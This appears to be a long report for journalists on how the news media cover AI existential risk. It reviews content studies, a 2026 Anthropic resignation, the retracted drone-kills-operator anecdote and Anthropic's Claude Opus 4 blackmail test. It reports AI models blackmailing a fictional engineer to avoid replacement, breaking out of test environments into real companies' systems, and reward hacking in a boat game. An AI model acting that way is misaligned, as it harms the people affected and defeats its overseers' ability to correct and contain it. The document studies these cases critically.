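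This result doesn't show a rise in talk of extinction. A reader may take "the dangers of AI" to mean killer robots or students who cheat, and the coders couldn't tell which the journalist meant. The sample also ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the 22-word statement came out, so it can include the reaction to the pause letter in March but misses nearly all of the reaction to the statement.

Other early research on this period is mixed. Roe and Perkins found that British headlines alternated between AI's potential to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. According to a preprint cited by Vicsek and colleagues, positive coverage still dominated.

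Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, divided the public debate into four narratives:

- **Existential risk:** future AI could escape human control, with results that might include extinction.
- **Effective accelerationism:** the benefits of fast development outweigh the risks, which are minimal.
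- **Immediate societal risks:** current problems such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access matter more than speculative ones.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

These labels work better for arguments than for people. Dan Hendrycks, for example, would belong under existential risk for the 22-word statement and under balanced risks for what he told the BBC about present harms. The Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from one co-author's university, reports that 46 percent of articles about generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined. A story about deepfakes is negative too, so the 46 percent doesn't measure how common the existential narrative was.

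### The share that deals with existential risk

The best estimate comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and managed to download 42,853, from news sites in 27 countries. The language model GPT-4o identified the articles that reported effects of AI and summarised the negative ones. It found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles. GPT-4o then sorted the effects into categories, and one article could belong to several.

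| Category | Share of articles with a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

The 7.2 percent is a share of the articles about harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of all the AI articles downloaded for the study. Reporting that "7 percent of AI news is about existential risk" would more than double the real share.

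The category is also wider than extinction. It includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, and AI whose aims run against human interests. The team's original codebook, based on the AI policies of governments and companies, had no such category. The researchers added existential risk after finding it in the news.

The machine coding adds some uncertainty. Two people first coded 1,060 of the summaries and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o matched their coding much less closely, so the researchers reported only categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the examples that people had found. It may still have missed some articles about existential risk and wrongly included others, so a journalist should be no more precise than "around 7 percent".

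Existential risk appeared in 9 percent of the European articles about harm and 6.7 percent of the North American ones. African outlets had the lowest share. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1 percent against 6.8 percent. The share reached 23.1 percent for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but they published very few of the articles, and 3 out of 13 would give that percentage.

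A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered six countries and used a different codebook, which had no separate category for existential risk. The nearest category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", applied to 20 percent of the American articles about harm. Treating this as the share about AI escaping control would give a figure about three times the North American one from the first study.

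The category also hid a political difference. It tended to cover complaints that ChatGPT's safeguards were crude and easy to break in left-leaning American outlets, and systems powerful enough to "annihilate" humankind in right-leaning ones. GPT-4o matched the human coders perfectly on this category in a test sample, which shows that coding can be completely reliable and still put two very different worries under one heading, the same ambiguity that makes "AI safety" hard to report.

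Allaham and colleagues concluded that existential risk was a small but "not entirely insignificant" part of the news, and that journalists were more concerned with harms people could already see. These findings are hard to reconcile with the impression Freethink described, of media "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023. Its main example was a *Time* cover from that June with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". Both descriptions could be fair. An average over 34 months can obscure a few weeks of heavy coverage. McCombs and Shaw took prominence into account when they measured the news agenda in 1968, but a simple count of articles gives a magazine cover the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone reads.

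### Whom journalists quote

In Brennen's British study, 33 percent of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Another study by Brennen and colleagues, of 30 years of American and British news, found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. Only 6 percent of the experts were women. Nguyen and Hekman found that one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles they studied.

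Vicsek and colleagues compared sources with tone. An article often cites several types of people, so the first five rows of the table overlap.

| Whom the article cites | Articles | Costs dominate | Benefits dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from a company | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| An expert outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| A politician or official | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| A former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
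| An activist | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Nobody with a stake in it | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, and only eight cited an activist. The experts outside companies were nearly as positive as the company sources, partly because many of them were university researchers talking about systems they were building. A reporter who calls a professor for an independent opinion should therefore ask what the professor is working on.

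The sources don't necessarily cause the tone. A story about a successful new product will probably quote its maker and be positive whoever else it quotes. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, costs dominated in 38 percent of those in *The New York Times* and 7 percent of those in the *Journal*.

The table is a poor guide to news about extinction, because company chiefs often give the warnings in those stories. Ryazanov and colleagues come closest to showing who gives warnings in the news. In 18 percent of the warnings they found, "AI" was part of the speaker's description, as in "AI experts warn". They also found more references to executives, politicians and other leaders after ChatGPT's release. But none of these counts separates people quoted about existential risk from people quoted about AI in general,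 so they don't show, for instance, whether reporters quote Geoffrey Hinton more often than his critics.

### Inevitability and other patterns that are hard to count

In discourse analysis, researchers interpret how articles present a subject instead of counting categories. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage this way in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their argument that the coverage was less a stream of hype than a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists become actors as well as narrators. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change, which the researchers see as a way of expressing existential fears.

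The most common message in the articles was that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is still open. Magalhães thinks that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists ended up "serving the interests of Big Tech", and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. A count of positive and negative articles would miss this criticism, because even a story full of dread can leave readers thinking that nobody can stop the companies.

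The nuclear comparison is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons may mean that AI could kill everyone, or that countries should sign a treaty about it. Horváthová (2025) used discourse analysis to examine how British news media portray AI as an existential risk and how this draws on science fiction. Because such a study selects articles for their subject, it can show what these portrayals are like, but not how often readers come across them.

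*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined the two approaches on a much larger scale. The researchers used software to find groups of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets, mostly from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. They concluded that people argue about three main questions: how developers should build AI, whether it is more like a tool or a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Existential risk comes up mainly in the third.

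In one study of tweets and newspaper articles, researchers gave the label "Existential Risk" to a group of words from Twitter that included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". The nearest group from newspapers, which they labelled "X-risk Campaigns", included "doomsday" but also "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons". Campaigns against autonomous weapons are usually about machines that choose whom to kill in a war, which is a different problem from human extinction. The labels are the researchers' own shorthand and don't show what share of articles or tweets was about existential risk.

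In the interviews, one software engineer said that when people use words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can backfire as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become just "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading opponent of building superintelligence, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The example makes this plausible, but they did not measure how often it happens.

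The interviewees work in AI and are not a sample of newspaper readers. **None of the study designs in this section shows what readers believed.** A reader may skip an alarming article, disbelieve it, or remember only its headline, and a researcher who has only the article can't tell which.

### Why the findings seem to clash

| Study | Period | What the researchers examined | What they found on existential risk |
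|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Published in 2018 | Sources and subjects in British news | No separate figure |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | Costs, benefits and sources in 208 articles from three US dailies | In "a few articles" |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | Sentences about AI on 18 free news sites | No separate figure, but vague threats roughly doubled |
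| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Types of harm, by article | 7.2% of articles about harm |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Types of harm, by article | Part of a broader "system safety" category |
| Magalhães and Smit | June 2020 to September 2023 | Recurring themes in three newspapers | Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change |
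| Anthis and colleagues | 2018 to 2024 | Groups of words, plus interviews | A topic on Twitter, with no share of coverage |

The findings differ partly because the coverage changed. Most of the evidence for industry-led coverage is from before ChatGPT's release, and the clearest evidence of growing alarm is from the months just after it. The studies also looked at different outlets. Because of paywalls, Ryazanov and colleagues left out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which are two of the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

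The remaining differences arise mostly because the researchers measured different things. "Industry-led" describes who is speaking, "alarmed" describes the language, and "cautious" describes the balance of costs and benefits. A single article can be all three. If a newspaper reports that Altman and other company chiefs have signed an extinction warning, Brennen would count the sources as industry, Ryazanov would find the word "warn", and Vicsek's coders would probably decide that costs dominate. Growing alarm in news coverage therefore doesn't show that journalists have become more independent of the companies.

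Researchers also disagree about what counts as hype. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as pervasive. Vicsek and colleagues, who defined it as very positive predictions combined with a rise in coverage, found little of it. They mention a broader definition that includes "doomsday hype", in which people expect AI to become enormously powerful and therefore catastrophic. By that definition, an extinction warning is hype, and a newspaper could print more hype while becoming much more negative about AI.

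The newest articles in any of these samples are from October 2024. Since then, the technology has advanced a great deal, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation put extinction back in the headlines in September 2026. Existential risk may now account for well over 7 percent of articles about harm, but a reporter would need a newer count to say so.

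## Three stories followed from the first claim to the checks

Following single stories helps show how words like "could" or "within ten years" are dropped between a speaker and a headline. Article counts, which measure how often a subject comes up in the news, miss this. This section follows three stories: a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, a US military drone that supposedly killed its operator in 2023, and a blackmail test that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

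These three stories can't represent AI coverage in general. All three became famous, and each began with a public statement that anyone can compare with the reporting. They leave out accurate stories that nobody shared and inaccurate ones that nobody checked. All the coverage is in English, and most of it is American. Three cases also can't show how often reporters make a particular mistake, or whether they make it more often when covering AI than when covering medicine or war.

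### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

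Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The people building AI, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he also thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

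Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at over 10 percent in the next ten years. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a longer summary in a personal capacity and recommended Coxon's thread. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, pointed out that former employees had made such claims before, and found Hubinger's response more shocking. Newport's title describes Hubinger's forecast as a threat, but Hubinger did not threaten anyone.

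Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the thread's reach at more than 100 million people overnight. The thread had 115 million views by Wednesday evening and over 150 million by Thursday. One person can view a post several times, so the audience was probably a good deal smaller than these figures.

Coxon gave interviews almost at once, speaking to Axios and the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper on Wednesday. On Thursday he appeared on The Megyn Kelly Show, whose *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) billed the appearance as his first long-form interview. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

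By then journalists were also writing about the coverage itself. On 19 September, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), from the public radio programme On the Media, discussed the "feverish debate". Three days later, Linehan (2026) wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in *The Irish Times*, that the reporting left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

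### What Hubinger and Marks could confirm

Coxon's message contains three claims, and most headlines ran them together.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the two colleagues supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers believe their work could kill everyone | Testimony from developers or, better, an anonymous staff survey | Testimony from two senior researchers |
| The chance is substantial | A probability, with an outcome, a deadline and reasons | One personal estimate, from Hubinger |
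| The developers are right | Evidence about AI systems and about how one could escape control | Some reasons from Marks, which others can check |

Hubinger and Marks are good sources for the first claim because they know what their colleagues say, and Hubinger was also speaking about his own belief. But "AI developers" covers many thousands of people, and staff who disagreed had little reason to join in. Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. He is well placed to observe this, but no company has yet tested it with an anonymous poll.

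Hubinger and Marks did not confirm everything Coxon said. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's was ten years. Marks wrote "the next few years" and widened the outcome to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Hubinger also did not endorse Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, since he thought the company was trying its best. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, accurately wrote that the two employees had confirmed "some of" Coxon's assertions.

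The second claim is needed because "could" is a weak word. Someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance also believes that AI could kill everyone. Only Hubinger gave a figure, and it is his opinion rather than a measurement of the risk. Nolan called it close to the 10 percent median in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The numbers are close, but the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. Hubinger gave at least the same probability to a narrower outcome in a much shorter time, so he is considerably more worried than the typical researcher who answered that question.

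Agreement among colleagues can't establish the third claim. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at the same company, read much the same research and talked to many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. Reasoning is more useful than agreement or a feeling of dread, because a reporter can check each point with an outside expert. Marks argued that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, that their methods only "nudge" it towards better behaviour, and that AIs from more than one developer had recently hacked their way out of test environments into real companies. He wrote that the plan, insofar as there was one, was to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

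### Changes to the dates and the number

The first inaccuracies were in the deadlines. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, opened with three researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", although only Coxon had given that deadline. They then quoted all three accurately, so a reader who continued could find the discrepancy. Williamson (2026) replaced Coxon's deadline with the longer one, inside quotation marks, in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, but the article included Coxon's actual words.

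In *Gambling with our lives*, a CNN report carried by a Californian television station, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman gave Hubinger's estimate as "under 10%", but he had written ">10%". The report turned his minimum into a maximum, probably because someone misread the symbol.

There were also smaller errors about Coxon's career. The headline on Fortune's copy of the Associated Press report referred to what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and by TechSpot's dates it was closer to two.

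Hubinger added the qualification that readers most needed in a follow-up post, where he explained that current models pose little risk and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Anthropic pointed to that post when CNN asked for comment, and Gold and colleagues included it. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) made a similar point about Coxon's own position more cheerfully, telling readers that they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet".

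Hardly anyone tested Coxon's comparison, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* did so in passing, by mentioning continued greenhouse gas emissions and a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. Whether Coxon is right depends on what he meant by danger. If he meant the chance that everyone dies, some specialists would agree, including Toby Ord, who attributes more than half of all existential risk this century to AI. If he meant harm that is already happening, the comparison would be hard to defend.

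### How four outlets framed the resignation

**CBS News** used the word "kill" in two headlines. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives Hubinger's figure without its ten-year limit. It also has an odd double hedge, because a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it will. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) promoted Coxon's remark that the development of AI doesn't look so different from "Terminator". Coxon made the comparison himself, so it would be unfair to blame the network for bringing in science fiction. In the summary of a video, *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*, Coxon alleges that neither company acts "ethically", but his word was "responsibly", which is a complaint more about care than morals.

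*Fortune* treated the resignation as a business story. Nolan reported it alongside the two companies' plans to sell shares to the public, with Anthropic reportedly approaching a valuation of $2 trillion, and noted that both would have to disclose risks to investors, "perhaps existential ones". Her article presents competition as the cause of the problem, but it also includes facts that don't suit either side. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions, yet on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

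*Scientific American* treated the incidents as a security problem. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, interviewed computer security experts. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. Unlike the CBS headlines, this frame gives readers a remedy. But Dinaburg declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work, so he did not contradict Coxon. The other expert, Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, described a less familiar threat than the headline suggests. She warned that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep, and that 10,000 coordinating agents would eventually find a way in.

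The Next Web framed the story differently on consecutive days. On Wednesday Stanciuc described "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone. She was the most careful of these writers about what Coxon had alleged, noting that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. She was less careful with Hubinger's phrase "not clearly on track", which she turned into a claim that the company is "not on a path to finding" a plan. On Thursday Constantin presented the story as a dispute between researchers and the Pentagon. This included opponents' views, but an official's dismissal and a researcher's estimate are different kinds of statement, and neither is evidence about what an AI can do.

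None of the four invented the story, but a CBS reader would have come away thinking about death, a *Fortune* reader about a race for money, and a *Scientific American* reader about hackers.

### Karl Bode's charges

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) treated the whole episode as a disgrace and accused the press of publishing a claim for which Coxon and others had offered "zero evidence". He also argued that doomsday talk helps AI companies by exaggerating what their software can do, making it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, distancing executives from their bad choices, and drawing attention away from other harms.

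The first charge misstates what Coxon claimed. Bode described the claim as saying that software has become sentient, escaped control and is thinking about killing everybody. In the passages that news organisations quoted, Coxon did not mention sentience, and he was predicting what systems "will soon be". He did have evidence for his claim about what developers believe, because two developers publicly confirmed it under their own names.

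A narrower version of the charge, that Coxon gave too few specifics, is much harder to answer. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon shared no emails or screenshots, named no project that a regulator could stop and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". VandeHei and Allen conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but printed them because the people who had seen unreleased models were worried. That worry is a reason to report the warnings, but not to present them as findings.

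Coxon's own interviews support this criticism. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called him a whistleblower in her headline, as did other outlets. The word suggests that he exposed hidden wrongdoing and had documents to prove it. He had no such documents, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was a dissenter who worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

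There was also evidence beyond a feeling. In July, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and then found a fourth. Hall reported that Anthropic at first described these mostly as operational failures. After the fourth, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

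These incidents are good evidence that a capable model can do serious things nobody asked it to do and that its developer may fail to contain it, but they are weak evidence about extinction. A model could break into a company's servers without being able to survive a determined effort to shut it down, let alone kill eight billion people. Bode is right that many reports jumped from the incidents to extinction. But he goes too far when he calls the fear "documentably false", because nobody can document today that a future system will be harmless.

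The charge that warnings serve the companies predates Coxon, and reporters repeat it in nearly every such story. Fortune's Associated Press report mentioned sceptics who see talk of extinction as a way to make products seem all-powerful, and VandeHei and Allen mentioned critics who think the companies want rules that only the largest firms could afford to follow. The charge has some merit, because a reputation for building the most powerful technology in history might well be valuable a few weeks before a share sale.

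Coxon pointed to his finances to answer the suspicion that he was promoting Anthropic for money. Anthropic employees must stay six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He left after four and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because he still holds equity in OpenAI. He gains if alarm raises the value of every leading AI company, and probably loses if it leads to the ban on improving models that he favours. Bode's remark that Coxon had already made "a small fortune" may be true, but Mills gave no amount.

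Other facts fit the marketing theory badly. Telling investors that your company has no plan for the central danger of its product is unlikely to help sell shares, and Hall thought that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. Coxon urged other researchers, whom Anthropic needs to build its models, to demand different conditions. When CNN called, the company pointed to the more reassuring of Hubinger's posts. If the fear were only for show, staff should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon reported that they sounded more alarmed in private, and VandeHei and Allen, who had talked to dozens of insiders over several months, also described them as increasingly spooked.

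The companies may still benefit from these warnings. A sincere warning can raise a share price, and an executive can believe in a danger while enjoying the attention it brings. But the benefit doesn't make the warning false, so a reporter who mentions who stands to gain still has to find out whether the claim is true.

Bode's remaining argument was about Coxon himself. He noted Coxon's brief time at Anthropic and quoted him on Fox News praising President Trump as a dealmaker and agreeing that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Readers may fairly trust Coxon's general judgment less because of this, but it has no bearing on what Hubinger believes, and most of the story's news value came to depend on Hubinger, who is more senior.

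### The drone that "killed" its operator

On 1 June 2023, two days after the 22-word statement about extinction came out, a story spread that seemed to show the danger in action. According to the story, an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its human operator in a simulation because the operator kept stopping it from scoring points.

The story began when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May. Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater (2023) wrote up the event for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the subheading "AI – is Skynet here already?" By their account, Hamilton described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human's final permission to strike. Sometimes the human refused,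 and the drone missed out on the points. "It killed the operator," they quoted him as saying. When its trainers began to deduct points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

The story appeals to safety researchers because its logic is sound. If a system's score depends only on destroyed targets, anyone who forbids an attack lowers the score, and removing that person raises it. Less dramatic examples of the same fault have really happened. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat kept circling to hit the same few targets and never finished the race.

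For several days Hamilton's anecdote sat in a long conference report that few people outside aviation would have read. Then people began sharing the passage on social media, and *Vice* ran it as "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The headline matched what Hamilton had reportedly said, including that the test was simulated, but no test had taken place.

Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told *Insider* that the service had not run any such simulation and that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context". On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction from Hamilton to its report. He said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added, and he didn't think anyone needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

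News organisations corrected the story quickly. *The Guardian* led with the Air Force's denial. *Vice* changed its headline to "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test". The new headline is accurate, but a hurried reader could still think a drone killed somebody in a test.

The mistake began with the person best placed to know, a named senior officer who was describing his own field to an audience, apparently in the words "we were training it in simulation". The journalists who repeated this had a real source, but only one, and most of them were copying a summary of a talk they had not heard.

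Reporters should also have asked what "simulation" meant. The word can mean software that learns through thousands of trial runs, a war game with human players, or a scenario talked through at a table. Only the first would show an AI discovering a strategy by itself. It would also require programmers to include the operator and the tower in the simulated world as things the drone could destroy. A reporter who asked why they had done that would probably have learned the truth in one phone call.

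The Air Force denied the original story and Hamilton, its only witness, retracted it, which leaves nothing to support it. Some people suspected that the Air Force had pressured him to take it back, an understandable suspicion given how much detail he was quoted as giving. As a thought experiment, the story can still show that a bad result follows if designers reward destruction and forget about obedience, but not that real designers would make that mistake, or that a real drone would find the loophole before somebody noticed.

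### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic did run the test and published the result itself. The *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025), a long safety report, came out with the two models on 22 May 2025. In one group of tests, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

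Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more freedom, it strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as sending pleas to decision-makers. The much-quoted 84 percent is the share of runs in which the model attempted blackmail under one version of the restricted scenario, where its replacement shared its values and was more capable.

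The same document describes such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. That description and the 84 percent figure can both be true, because researchers had to construct an unusual situation to get the behaviour, and in that situation it was frequent.

Headline writers had to choose which of these conditions to keep.

| Outlet | Headline | What a reader of the headline would miss |
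|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | "Anthropic's new Claude model blackmailed an engineer having an affair in test runs" | The engineer did not exist |
| BBC | "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" | It was a test, with only two options |
| TechCrunch | "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline" | It was a test, and no real engineer tried |
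| *Fortune* | Claude Opus 4 "threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down" | It was a test, and the affair was invented |

The articles described the test better than their headlines did. TechCrunch explained in its second paragraph that the company was fictional. The BBC reported that the model had only two choices and that it preferred ethical methods when it had more. Somebody who read either article to the end would have understood the test reasonably well, but somebody who saw only the headline might have thought the model had tried to blackmail a real employee. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because "Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a safety test" is shorter than three of the four headlines and includes the most important facts.

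Some critics made the reverse mistake and dismissed the result because the scenario was contrived. They argued that a model trained on human writing had recognised the plot of a thriller and supplied the next scene. That may be part of the explanation, but a contrived test can still be informative. Engineers drive cars into walls to find out what happens in conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Anthropic's 84 percent doesn't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, just as a crash test doesn't measure how often people crash.

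Anthropic followed up a month later with *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in similar invented settings. Models from every developer behaved this way at least some of the time, so headlines that presented blackmail as peculiar to Claude were misleading. Anthropic was only the first company to publish such a result. The researchers knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was merely acting out a story, but it isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its beliefs may be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

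In 2025, readers could take "in a test" to mean that nobody had been harmed. A year later they no longer could, because OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Claude models had also got into real companies' systems while being tested. A headline about such an incident now needs to make clear both whether it happened in a test and whether the victim was real.

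## Interview questions and checking methods that clarify a claim

Reporters can often clear up an ambiguous claim by asking the speaker one more question. Transcripts are the best evidence of how this works, because they record who introduced a word, what the interviewer asked next and whether the speaker then changed the claim. They are weaker evidence of what a speaker believes, since people sometimes misunderstand a question or give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

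### Peter Thiel on the human race

In June 2025 Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*, interviewed Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reprinted the part about humanity's future. Douthat said that some people deeply involved in AI see it as a way to create a successor species or to merge minds with machines. He then asked whether this was a fantasy, whether it was hype, whether people were raising money by pretending to build "a machine god", whether it was delusion, and whether Thiel worried about it. Thiel answered, "Um, yeah," without making clear which of the five questions he was answering.

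Douthat then said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, and added, "right?" Thiel said "Uh". When Douthat told him he was hesitating, Thiel said he didn't know and twice started a sentence without finishing it. Douthat remarked on how long the hesitation was, and Thiel objected that there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel said yes, but added that he would also like us to "radically solve these problems", and talked about overcoming death.

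Heer concluded that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are "sick of the human species". Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* was also highly critical, but conceded that Thiel had said nothing "overtly monstrous". Its author was disturbed instead by how Thiel treated such important questions.

The hesitation shows only that Thiel had no ready answer to a question most people would answer immediately. He might want machines to replace us, or he might have been wondering whether "the human race" includes people whom technology has made immortal, or he might have suspected a trap after so many questions in a row. His complaint about implicit questions would make sense if he was unsure what Douthat meant, although people also say such things to gain time. His eventual "yes" is better evidence than the pause because it answers a clear question. But by then he knew which answer Douthat expected, and almost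 any public figure would have given it.

Douthat made the question a leading one by adding "right?", which signaled to Thiel which answer was acceptable. A leading question can reveal that somebody resists the easy answer, but not what they believe instead. Douthat could have asked a question about whom Thiel counts as human, to which either a yes or a no would have been more informative than Thiel's pause. For example, he could have asked, "Suppose that in 200 years everyone is a digital mind, and nobody was forced to become one. Has the human race survived?"

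### Malo Bourgon on superintelligence

The easiest follow-up is to ask the same question again. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), host Spencer Greenberg asked Malo Bourgon what the biggest AI companies claim they are trying to build. Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, answered that most of them are trying to build superintelligence. When Greenberg asked what he meant by that, Bourgon said that people want a crisp definition but he didn't think there was a standard one.

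Greenberg followed up by asking, "What do they mean?" Bourgon then described a system that is better at every cognitive task than any human, and likely better than all humans combined. He said even "Einstein, but for everything" understates the gap, which he compared to the one between an average person and a mouse or an ant.

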